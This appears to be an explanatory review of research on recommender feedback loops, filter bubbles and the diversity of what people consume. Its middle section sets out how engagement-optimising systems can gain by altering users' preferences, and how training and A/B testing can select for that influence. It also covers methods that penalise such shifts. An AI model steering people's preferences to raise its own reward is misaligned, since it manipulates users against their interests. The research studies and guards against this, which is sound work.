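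Hearing a song too often can also make people sick of it. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's theory that two opposing processes make liking rise with exposure at first and then fall.

In a theoretical 2026 article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, the marketing professor Samsun Knight put this curve into a model of a service that chooses what people hear. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight explains how such a service can predict people's responses very well and still serve them badly.

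An invented example shows how accurate predictions could narrow taste. Mara's enjoyment of jazz is 8 out of 10 if she hears it now and then, but 3 if she hears it every day. Folk is unfamiliar, so she would enjoy it at 2 today, but at 8 after a few months of occasional listening. A service that always plays what she will enjoy most tonight keeps playing jazz every day, because it correctly predicts a 3 for jazz and a 2 for folk. If it had played folk occasionally for a few months, it could then have alternated between two styles she enjoyed at 8.

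Knight describes two mistakes that lead to this result. The first is measuring over too short a period. Companies usually run tests for weeks or months, but a taste for a new genre can take years to develop, so even Spotify's 60-day measure of podcast listening would miss most of that change. The second is treating Mara's response as a fixed fact about the music. The service takes the 2 for folk as evidence that folk is bad, but the 2 is low partly because the service has never played her any. The data it collects keep confirming its predictions, which economists call a self-confirming equilibrium.

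*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a version of this trap called straddling. The service alternates between a good item the user is sick of and a worse item, shown just often enough to confirm that it is worse. The service never learns that the user would enjoy the good item again after a break from it.

In Knight's simulations, which included 1,000 trials, moderate errors in the service's predictions improved people's long-run enjoyment by spacing out favourites and introducing unfamiliar styles. Large errors made things worse. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that this doesn't mean inaccurate systems are better in general, because a service could introduce variety on purpose. The model also contains no data from real subscribers, but researchers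 could test its prediction that services aiming for short-term engagement should produce narrower recommendations and quicker boredom than human editors do.

Knight illustrates the model with hip-hop, arguing that an algorithm in control of all music discovery in 1978 would have tested hip-hop on disco fans, recorded little engagement and stopped recommending it. But radio stations run by people also neglected hip-hop for years, and it survived because it had started at block parties that no station controlled. The example shows the danger of having only one route to new music, whether a person or an algorithm controls it.

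### Changing the assumptions

Most of these models leave out at least one of three things: unexpected recommendations from the service, music the person finds elsewhere, and boredom. The two-genre example shows how much the first two matter. The last row of this table uses a figure from Deezer, where Villermet and colleagues found that algorithms chose 14% of plays.

| How Mara's songs are chosen | Jazz's long-run share |
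|---|---|
| In proportion to past plays | Anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| Always the heavier genre | 0% or 100% |
| The heavier genre, with 10% of songs picked at random | 5% or 95% |
| In proportion to past plays, with 10% of songs picked at random | 50%, but very slowly |
| The heavier genre for 14% of songs, and Mara's own even mix for the rest | 43% or 57% |

In the fourth row, random picks erase an early lead, but very slowly. On average, total plays must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap between jazz's share and 50%. A service that compared completion rates could learn much sooner that Mara likes both genres equally.

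The last row suggests that one genre cannot take over if people choose most of their own music. That may be too optimistic, since some of Mara's own choices could have started as recommendations. An app that picks nearly everything a person sees would be closer to the second or third row.

Music from outside her recommendations is especially useful while Mara is still discovering her taste. After she has heard 100 slow saxophone tracks and one fast one, a single slow track without a saxophone halves the variance of her estimates of how much she likes slow music and how much she likes saxophones. Another slow saxophone track changes almost nothing. Mara could therefore learn more about her taste from one evening with a friend's record collection than from months of similar recommendations.

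If exposure changes taste, outside listening may only delay the narrowing. At the 57% share in the table, Mara hears 140 more jazz songs than folk songs in every thousand. In Dean and Morgenstern's model with η fixed at 0.1, that difference multiplies the ratio of jazz to folk in her taste by more than 600,000. They also analyse a version in which each play affects her less than the one before. If η starts at 1 and falls in inverse proportion to the number of songs she has heard, the same thousand songs multiply the ratio by only about 2.6. Whether a small imbalance matters therefore depends on how quickly people become less impressionable, which cannot be determined from the model.

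Boredom counteracts reinforcement. If Mara tires a little of jazz with each song and regains her interest in it while she listens to folk, a service that follows her responses will switch between the two even if no one designed it to. *Discovery Dynamics* cites research on repeat consumption that found a similar cycle, in which people discover something, play it often and then move on.

But boredom only helps with styles Mara already enjoys. If folk still sounds strange to her, a service that follows her responses will replace overplayed jazz with her next-favourite familiar style. An occasional random folk song may not change this, because she would probably skip it before hearing enough folk to like it.

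## The case that systems gain by changing what people want

In most models of narrowing, people's tastes change as a side effect of being shown what they already seem to like. A more worrying argument is that changing people can itself raise a service's score. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives the example of a social network whose algorithm picks posts to maximise clicks. The algorithm could learn which posts each person likes to click on, but it could also make people more predictable and then show them posts they will almost certainly click. Russell suggests, without giving figures, that it is easier to predict which posts people with more extreme political views will click.

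A system can learn to change what people want without anyone intending it. When engineers choose clicks as the reward, training strengthens whatever behaviour brings in more clicks. If a few weeks of angry posts turn a casual reader into a heavy clicker, training can favour angry posts even if no one at the company knows why they work.

A system may also gain more from some preferences than others for reasons besides predictability. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a service may have more content to suit one preference than another, or that strong preferences may produce more engagement than mild ones.

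### When changing someone pays

Suppose Mara has broad tastes, and a music service gets an average reward of 0.6 a week from her. If it instead played her only a single style that she likes less, it would get just 0.4 a week at first. After two weeks, her taste would narrow to that style, and the service would get 0.9 a week from then on.

| Weeks counted | Leave her taste alone | Change her taste |
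|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

A system that looks one week ahead never makes the change, because it counts the initial loss and none of the later gain. If it looks three weeks ahead, it still does better by leaving her alone, but at four weeks it does better by changing her.

Many systems have no fixed horizon and instead give less weight to later rewards, multiplying by a number γ for each step into the future. If γ is 0, only the present counts. In this example, the two totals are:

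leave her alone: 0.6 / (1 − γ)

change her: 0.4 + 0.4γ + 0.9γ² / (1 − γ).

The second is larger when γ² is above 0.4, which means γ above about 0.63.

The narrow style is still worth only 0.4 a week by Mara's original taste, so four weeks of it are worth 1.6, compared with 2.4 if the service had left her alone. The service records an improvement because it scores the last two weeks by her new taste.

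Russell distinguishes such a preference change from a preference update, in which someone learns more about what they already liked. If the two weeks had shown Mara that she had always been disposed to love this style, the service would have helped her, but its reward would be the same as if it had changed her preferences.

### Preferences as part of the state

The general argument treats a person's preferences as part of the state of the world, which the system's actions can alter. If aₜ is what the service shows at step t, θₜ is the person's preferences at that moment and H is the horizon, the system maximises

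R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θ_H, a_H),

where R is predicted satisfaction or engagement, and θₜ₊₁ depends on both θₜ and aₜ. A policy is the system's rule for choosing each action. Because today's action affects tomorrow's preferences, the best policy takes into account which preferences will be easiest to satisfy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove when this creates an incentive to influence people. In their simplest case, a person has one of two sets of preferences, and one action permanently moves them from the first to the second. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. The reward lost in making the change can delay this but not prevent it, because it is lost only once. In Mara's case,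 the average is 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it, so an optimal system with a long enough horizon would change her preferences.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that a system has an incentive to change people's opinions only if its content affects those opinions and the changed opinions affect its score. Engineers could try to cut the link between opinions and score by rewarding the system for the clicks it would get if people's opinions had not changed. But *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that engineers usually build their model of the user from past clicks, which already reflect how people changed in response to what they saw. The model's predictions can therefore bring the incentive back.

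A longer horizon can also remove the incentive to show clickbait, which gets a click now but loses some of the user's trust in the service. A one-step system shows clickbait because it doesn't count the later losses. Carroll and Foote's team note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also lets a system learn slower kinds of influence, such as changes that take a month to produce, so no single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

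### How short-sighted training can favour long-term influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show that a system that looks only one step ahead may still cause auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could score better by predicting more accurately or by ending up with more predictable readers. Its readers could become more predictable because the less predictable ones left, or because the same people changed their interests.

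Such shifts can be good. A collision warning changes how a driver behaves, which makes the predicted collision less likely, as its designers intended. The problem arises when a system improves its score in a way its designers did not want.

Krueger and his co-authors call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise performance, and "revealed" if the training method would teach that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. It is "pursued" only if the system behaves that way. They designed two very simple tests to find out which training methods reveal an incentive.

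In one test, a system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. The system can therefore make its later predictions easier by accepting a larger error now.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous choice. Each time it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A system that considers only the current round should never cooperate, so cooperation suggests that training has revealed the longer-term incentive.

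Ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the systems often failed, even though each one still learned only from its immediate reward. Copies whose earlier actions had raised their later rewards did better in these comparisons, so the selection process kept them.

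Some failed even when selection happened after every round, probably because a system that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated in the previous round too, so its current score includes the benefit. The same correlation can mislead a single system. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards and used no outer selection.

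They also simulated a news service in which showing someone an article increased their interest in similar articles, and people came back more often if the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed people's interests faster and further and changed the mix of readers faster. Because the researchers built the readers' responses into the simulation, it shows that selection can increase such shifts but not how easily real readers change.

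One remedy, called context swapping, moves each system between copies of the environment, so the later effects of its actions reach a different system. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Forecasting a shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and their co-authors propose that, before releasing a new recommender, companies estimate how it would change people. Their method infers people's preferences from their choices, assuming that people are more likely to pick something if they like it more or if the service offers more of it.

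A neural network then uses the lists the service showed a person and what the person picked to estimate their preferences at the next step. The choice model uses this estimate to predict their next choice. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the real choices, so the network implicitly learns how preferences respond to content.

To test a new recommender, the researchers have it choose a list for a simulated person. They draw the person's choice from the predicted probabilities, add the list and the choice to the person's history, and repeat. They average many runs to forecast how people's preferences would develop. They also train networks to estimate what someone's preferences were at the start and how they would have developed under a different recommender, which is useful if the existing recommender has already changed people's preferences.

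#### Safe shifts and the penalty

The researchers somewhat trust some paths that a person's preferences could take, which they call "safe shifts", and treat large departures from them as a warning. They do not try to define every harmful change. On one path, the person keeps their initial preferences. Another is the "natural" path that preferences would take if a recommender chose content at random.

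They measure the departure by asking how much the person would have valued the same choices with the safe preferences. The penalised recommender maximises

value by current preferences + w₁ × value by initial preferences + w₂ × value by natural preferences.

The experiments gave all three parts equal weight. Suppose random recommendations would have left Mara's taste unchanged. Leaving her taste alone for four weeks scores 2.4 on each part, or 7.2 in total. Changing it scores 2.6 by her current preferences but only 1.6 on each of the other two parts, or 5.8 in total. The penalised system therefore leaves her taste alone, and with these numbers it would do so over any time horizon.

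But the penalty only reduces what the system gains by influencing people. If Mara's narrowed taste yielded more than 1.0 a week instead of 0.9, then over a long enough horizon the system would again gain by changing her.

#### What the simulations found

The researchers tested the method on simulated people whose true preferences were known. Each person's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. People chose less randomly when their taste was near 80 or 270 degrees, especially 270, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The simulated people expected future lists to resemble the latest one, and they gradually adopted preferences that suited the content they expected to see.

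When recommendations were random, people mostly drifted toward one of these points. A long-horizon recommender drove them toward the other, where engagement was higher. A one-step recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The table shows the value of people's choices as judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
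| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but people's choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty greatly improved the long-horizon recommender on both safe measures. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, leaving engagement lower than with the one-step system with no penalty. A company might be reluctant to give up that much engagement.

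These recommenders trained on the simulated people themselves. When the researchers trained the penalised long-horizon recommender on their learned model instead, it did almost as well, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures.

The learned model was less reliable at estimating how bad a recommender was. It scored choices under the unpenalised long-horizon system at 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system higher overall, so a company could use such a forecast to choose the better of the two, but might wrongly conclude that the worse one was acceptable.

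The test also favoured the method in some ways. The researchers generated 10,000 histories and trained the model on 7,500 of them. About half of the 10,000 came from a recommender that chose at random most of the time, which made it easier to estimate the effects of random recommendations. A real service may have little data of this kind. The method also depends on the choice model, although its estimates remained fairly accurate when the researchers made that model somewhat wrong.

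### Is random drift natural?

Carroll, Dragan and their co-authors would ideally define natural drift as how someone's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody has data on such a person, so the researchers use random recommendations as an approximation. These prevent the algorithm from steering people, but what people see still depends on the mix of content in the catalogue. If 80% of a service's songs are pop, about 80% of the songs recommended to Mara would be pop, and her "natural" taste would develop in response to that mix.

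Random content may also change people in ways they would not welcome. In the model by Hązła and colleagues, it splits the population into opposite camps. If people behaved that way, a recommender could polarise its users as much as random content does and still match the natural baseline.

Natural drift can also be worse than what a good recommender could achieve. If Mara would otherwise have settled into a rut, a service that helped her out of it would be penalized for moving away from the baseline. The initial-preference measure similarly penalizes the service when she grows to like something new. The researchers accept that their penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

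Serving someone's natural preferences can even create a new incentive to influence them. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. Without help he would keep wanting to be one, so an assistant that serves his natural preferences pushes him to become a poet. His preferences then change, and he is unhappy. Matching natural preferences therefore does not settle which changes are acceptable.

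In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a baseline differently, scoring each action as if the person's preferences had developed as they would under a default action. By this measure, the narrow style would earn 0.4 in each of Mara's four weeks, and the system would gain nothing by changing her preferences. Experiments alone can measure this score only for effects one step ahead, so for later effects engineers also need assumptions about how people change.

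Removing the incentive does not stop a system from changing people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues hope that people resist accidental change, and compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this way. Musical tastes may be less stable if ordinary recommendations push tastes to extremes, as some models predict.

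### Would real recommenders do this?

#### Short horizons

Many recommenders predict only the next response, and a system that looks one week ahead would never accept the loss involved in changing what Mara wants. Russell concedes in an endnote that a simple model trained on recorded examples may not have the effect he describes. He makes an exception for companies that use A/B testing, which compares versions of a system on different groups of users.

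Suppose a company compares two recommenders, neither of which looks ahead. One plays varied music, and the other plays a narrow range that changes people's tastes after two weeks, as in Mara's case. The varied recommender does better in a three-week test, but the narrow one does better in a four-week test. If the company runs the longer test, it releases the narrow recommender, perhaps without noticing that people's tastes have changed. The longer test includes more of the later gains from changing tastes, so the company can select for that effect even though the algorithm doesn't plan for it.

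Systems are most likely to gain by changing what people want when a company chooses designs by long-run retention (how many people keep using the service). A test that lasts for weeks or months would favour any influence that raises retention within that time. Companies also usually keep each person on the same version throughout a test, so a version benefits from the changes it causes in people.

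Krueger and colleagues' experiments support this argument, but they probably involve stronger selection than most companies apply. Population-based training in the news simulation compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and repeatedly copied the best. A company might compare only a few designs over a month. In the simple tests, smaller populations and longer gaps between rounds of selection led to fewer failures. But companies keep comparing designs for years.

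Some recommenders also optimize for long-term results. Carroll, Dragan and their co-authors cite work at YouTube and Meta that used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes using language models to simulate people's future interactions and estimate long-term value. It presents this as a remedy for systems that exploit passing impulses at the expense of satisfaction and retention. This approach could help with clickbait and still increase what systems gain by changing people's preferences.

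#### Crude models of people

A recommender may also have too little information about people to gain by changing them. Russell suggests in an endnote that it needs no explicit theory of psychology, because a history of interactions can implicitly represent a person's state. The Yandex recommender already works from such a history, but predicting what two weeks of unfamiliar music will do to someone is much harder than predicting what they will play next.

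Suppose the attempt to narrow Mara's taste works only half the time, and otherwise she returns to yielding 0.6 a week. Over four weeks, the attempt yields an average of 2.3, compared with 2.4 from leaving her alone. It would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to do better than leaving her alone. Over 20 weeks, however, it would be worthwhile even if it worked on only one person in 13. A long horizon can make unreliable influence worthwhile, though the system still has to detect a small average gain when people's listening also changes for many other reasons.

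The news simulation gives some support to this objection. Among recommenders with low accuracy, population-based training produced smaller shifts than ordinary training. It produced larger shifts only when accuracy was above 60%, so more accurate models could make the problem worse.

People can also respond to attempts to influence them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who gradually click less, which limits how far their opinions drift in the long run. This can suit people who care a lot about keeping their original opinions, but they eventually stop clicking and lose whatever they enjoyed on the service. A system that accounted for this would also have less to gain from influencing them.

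#### An incentive is not a learned behaviour

Even if changing what people want would raise a system's score, the system may never learn to do it. Learning what changes people may be too hard, or the system may rely on easier ways to raise the score. Carroll, Dragan and their co-authors acknowledge that they set up their simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on the incentive to change people, and that real settings may differ.

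A system may also show the same content simply because it gets clicks straight away. In a discussion of *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suggests that training would probably favour extreme political videos for this reason, even if they did not make people more predictable. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of X, formerly Twitter, that fits this explanation. The study found that the "For You" feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest, which could happen even if the system gained nothing from changing people's views.

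Russell goes further and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of click-maximising algorithms. The argument about incentives cannot establish this, and the study that used bots to imitate YouTube viewers found no pull toward extremes.

A better test is whether a recommender would behave differently if people reacted differently to its content. *Discovering Agents* uses this kind of adaptation to identify goal-directed influence. Engineers could train one recommender on simulated people whose preferences respond to content and another on people whose preferences stay fixed. If both learned to show the same angry posts, any change in people's views would be a side effect. If only the first did, training would have rewarded it partly for changing people's views. Researchers who know only that people's views changed after they used a service cannot tell these cases apart.

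## Does recommendation narrow what people choose?

Services record what people choose, so researchers can measure the variety of those choices much more directly than changes in what people want. Still, the published results seem to conflict, with some studies finding that recommendations narrow each person's choices and others finding that they broaden them. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed that a recommender can lead each person to new products and still reduce collective diversity by leading everyone to the same ones. Much of the remaining conflict arises because researchers compare people's choices with different things: their own earlier choices, the choices of people who ignore recommendations, or what they would have chosen with another recommender or none.

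### People who follow recommendations and people who don't

The weakest evidence comes from studies that observe people without assigning them to groups. *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) used tags to measure how varied each person's films were on the film site MovieLens. The films the site recommended to a person became slightly less varied over time. People who took the recommendations narrowed less than people who didn't, and they gave their films higher ratings. The researchers compared the two groups at the start and end of their rating histories, according to GroupLens' blog post about the study, *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity* (2014).

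Curiosity could produce this result even if the recommendations had no effect. Suppose Mara likes trying unfamiliar films and Tom prefers what he knows. Mara is more likely than Tom to follow a recommendation and to keep watching varied films. Checking that the two groups started out watching equally varied films would not rule this out, because curious people may keep watching varied films for longer.

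Sun (2023) cites the MovieLens study for the claim that people's choices narrow over time even without recommendations. That claim goes a little beyond the data, because people who ignored the recommendations were still using a site built to provide them.

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) found that people who listened more through recommendations had less varied listening, measured by how similar a person's songs were to one another. People whose listening became more varied over time also relied less on recommendations and chose more for themselves.

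Self-selection could explain this result too. Someone who wants more of the same can leave the choice to Spotify, while someone who wants a change searches. A randomised experiment by Anderson and colleagues gives this explanation some support. Recommendations worked better on people whose listening was less varied, so those people have more reason to rely on them. The change over time has a similar explanation. If Mara becomes curious about folk, she will search more and her listening will become more varied, even if recommendations never narrowed it.

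Villermet and colleagues concluded from their Deezer data that the link between recommendation and diversity depends on the type of user.

### Three field experiments

Random assignment removes self-selection, because the groups then differ only by chance and in what the service shows them. Three large experiments measured both individual and collective diversity. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports an experiment at a large North American retailer. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports the Spotify podcast experiment, which ran for two weeks in 2019. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 60-day experiment at Netflix in early 2025.

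| Experiment | People | Recommendations tested | Comparison group | Individual diversity | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | 1,138,238 shoppers | Products that similar shoppers bought or viewed | No recommendations | Unchanged or higher | Lower |
| *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* | 852,937 Spotify subscribers | Podcasts chosen from each person's music history | Podcasts popular with people of the same age, gender and country | 11.5% lower among listeners | 6.0% higher |
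| Aridor and colleagues | 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers | A recommender that kept receiving updates | The same recommender without the updates | 1.2% more titles per person | Plays 1.2% less concentrated |

#### Shopping with and without recommendations

The retail experiment is the only one of the three with a comparison group that saw no recommendations. The retailer sold 82,290 products and used lists such as "people who bought this also bought". These lists helped shoppers explore new products, but similar shoppers explored the same ones, so total sales became more concentrated. Lists based on purchases had a larger effect than lists based on views.

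Niche products still sold more than they would have without recommendations. Suppose recommendations raise sales of a popular kettle from 100 to 130 and of an obscure one from 10 to 11. The maker of the obscure kettle is better off, but its share of sales falls from 9.1% to 7.8%.

#### Podcasts for one person or for a whole age group

The Spotify experiment involved people in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people like them.

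The researchers measured individual diversity with Shannon entropy:

H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …),

where each s is the share of a person's listening in one of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime. Entropy is 0 if everything falls in one category and 0.69 if the person divides their listening equally between two.

The result depends on whether people who play no podcasts are counted. Among listeners, average entropy fell by 11.5%. Across everyone in the experiment, it rose by 21%, because someone who plays no podcasts has an entropy of 0 and the personalised shelf raised the number of listeners by 36%.

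Comparing only listeners causes another problem, because the personalised shelf attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf. Their entropy fell by 0.07, from a typical level of about 0.6, so new listeners do not explain the narrowing. This estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between people who would have listened with either shelf and those who listened only because the shelf was personalised.

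It is less clear how much the narrowing matters. A podcast can have several category tags, and the researchers split each play equally among them. A person who plays a single podcast scores 0.69 if it is tagged "comedy" and "stories", but 0 if it is tagged only "comedy". The researchers could not tell how much of the fall came from people playing podcasts with fewer tags. The shelf also disappeared once a person had played or followed any podcast, so the experiment mostly tested how people start listening.

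Collective diversity, measured as how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix, rose by 6%. Listening also became less concentrated on the top shows, with the Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most popular podcasts falling from 0.69 to 0.64.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* also cites a 2019 field experiment on a news website, in which personalisation narrowed what individuals read, even in sections that were not personalised.

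#### Two months of improvements at Netflix

The retail and Spotify experiments tested recommenders that are now old, so Netflix's experiment is a better guide to what happens as a modern system improves. One group kept the recommender as it was in February 2025, while the other received every update released over the next 60 days. All six researchers worked for Netflix.

The updates moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly toward the next 45%. The bottom half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. Concentration, measured by the sum of squares, fell 5.7% for recommendations but only 1.2% for plays, because people also search for titles and continue shows they have started.

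Aridor and colleagues attribute the shift to differences in how much data each title generates. When a recommender has little evidence that someone would like a less popular film, it tends to recommend a hit instead. Better algorithms need less evidence, so they can match more people with moderately popular titles. The least popular titles still have too little data to benefit much.

This could also explain why the retailer's sales became more concentrated. Its lists depended on past purchases and views, so they could do little to promote products with few of either. The Netflix model by Zielnicki and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since it predicts that returning to a basic version of the service's older method would make viewing over a third more concentrated.

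The diversity of what each person watched probably rose slightly too. The number of different titles per person increased by 1.2%, while total plays, which count each episode of a series separately, increased by 0.62%. But ten crime dramas count as ten titles, so people may have watched more titles without watching more kinds of content. Both groups also had personalised recommendations, so the experiment cannot show how varied their viewing would have been without them.

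### A feed that had missed something

Another recent experiment tested whether a live recommender can overlook something people would enjoy, like the service that stops playing Mara folk. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed.

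The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterward. The researchers think the feed had been showing some people too little celebrity content for the recommender to detect that they liked it. The campaign provided that data, and the recommender then showed them more related videos.

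The random assignment clearly shows that the campaign raised use. The explanation is less certain, because it relies on changes in what the feed showed and on which users responded most. The experiment does not show that people's viewing became more varied, but it suggests that a service's own data can give it too narrow a picture of its users, and that briefly changing what it shows can correct that picture.

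### Two simulations with opposite headlines

A feedback loop may take years to have its full effect, so researchers also run longer simulations that start from real records. Two studies by largely the same team seem to contradict each other. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* used the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers and concluded that the loop raises individual diversity while lowering collective diversity. Individual diversity rose mostly among medium and heavy buyers and changed very little among light ones. Four months later, Barlacchi and colleagues reported that individual diversity falls over time.

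The newer study simulated two years of choices by 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The researchers tested eight recommenders, retraining them as the simulated people made new choices. They also varied the share of choices taken from the recommendations, called the adoption rate, from 0% to 100%.

The answer depends on which results they compare:

- **Different adoption rates at the end of the two years.** People who followed more recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly. The difference was large on Last.fm and small on Amazon.
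- **The same adoption rate over time.** People's consumption became less even as the months passed, whatever the adoption rate.

Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory. But they report that diversity declined over time at every adoption rate they considered, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so the trend does not show that recommendations caused the decline. Comparing different adoption rates at the same moment is a better way to find the effect of following recommendations. By that comparison, recommendations mostly made simulated people's consumption more even than it would otherwise have been, although it still became less varied over time.

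Part of the decline may also come from the measure, which is the Gini coefficient of everything a person has consumed so far. Suppose Mara plays one favourite song and one new song every week. After one week, she has played two songs once each, so her Gini coefficient is 0. After ten weeks, she has played her favourite ten times and ten other songs once each, so the coefficient is 0.41. By this measure her listening has become much less diverse, although her habits are the same and she has heard more songs.

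Under one recommender on Last.fm, people spread their plays more evenly, but almost entirely among artists they already listened to, so more even consumption doesn't necessarily mean more exploration.

The collective results varied with the recommender and the market. On Amazon, that same recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed its suggestions to 0.95 when everybody did, and some recommenders made people's purchases much more alike. On Last.fm, collective diversity changed little under most recommenders, and similarity between users rose by 15% at most.

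### Restaurants and the people in them

Recommendations can also affect whom people meet. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated three years of restaurant trips in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, using phone location data for 4,000 to 8,000 residents per area. The simulated residents kept their real schedules, but a recommender that retrained every week chose where they ate.

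The researchers divided residents into four income groups according to their home neighbourhood. They then calculated what share of each person's exposure to others at these venues was to each group, and measured segregation as

S = ⅔ × (|q₁ − ¼| + |q₂ − ¼| + |q₃ − ¼| + |q₄ − ¼|),

where the q's are the four shares. S is 0 if someone meets all four groups equally and 1 if they meet only one. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.27, close to the average for Boston residents' real visits.

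The accuracy score in the next table measures how high each algorithm ranked the places people actually visited on later trips. The last column gives the share of venues that no simulated resident visited in a three-month period near the end of the simulation.

| Boston recommender | Accuracy | Segregation | Unvisited venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own most-visited places | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
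| Places similar to those the person visits | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| Places that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Places people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |
| Real visits, for comparison | | 0.291 | |

The most accurate recommender also increased segregation the most in all four areas, by 15% to 21% compared with people's real visits. It was accurate because people often return to familiar places, and it sent them back to those even more often. In Boston, segregation in the lowest income group, which was already the most segregated, rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

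The two least accurate recommenders lowered income segregation by sending people of different incomes to the same places. This also reduced variety across the population, making residents' visits four to six times as similar to one another as in the real data.

To isolate the feedback loop, Weng and colleagues repeated each simulation with a recommender that trained only once. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited venues. A restaurant with no visits in the previous four months dropped out of the training data, so the recommender could not suggest it again.

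In the main simulations, residents followed a recommendation on every restaurant trip. Real people don't do this, so the effects in a real city would probably be smaller. When the researchers lowered the adoption rate in Boston to as little as 25%, the recommenders kept the same order from most to least segregating. A venue that no simulated resident visited could still have customers among people the researchers did not simulate.

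### When an AI agent chooses

People who use a recommender still make the final choice, but they can delegate that choice to an AI agent. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested how delegating affects variety. In the first of two studies, the researchers took 100 pages followed by each of 1,000 American Facebook users, sorted each user's pages into 50 pairs, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. They used random picks as the baseline because the user had followed both pages in each pair, so picking at random would preserve that user's own mix of popular and obscure interests.

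A generic agent, which knew nothing about the person, picked pages that were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than the baseline, meaning that more people followed them. A personalised agent received the person's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Its picks were only 0.08 standard deviations less distinctive than the baseline, but it reduced the range of topics more than the generic agent did, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21.

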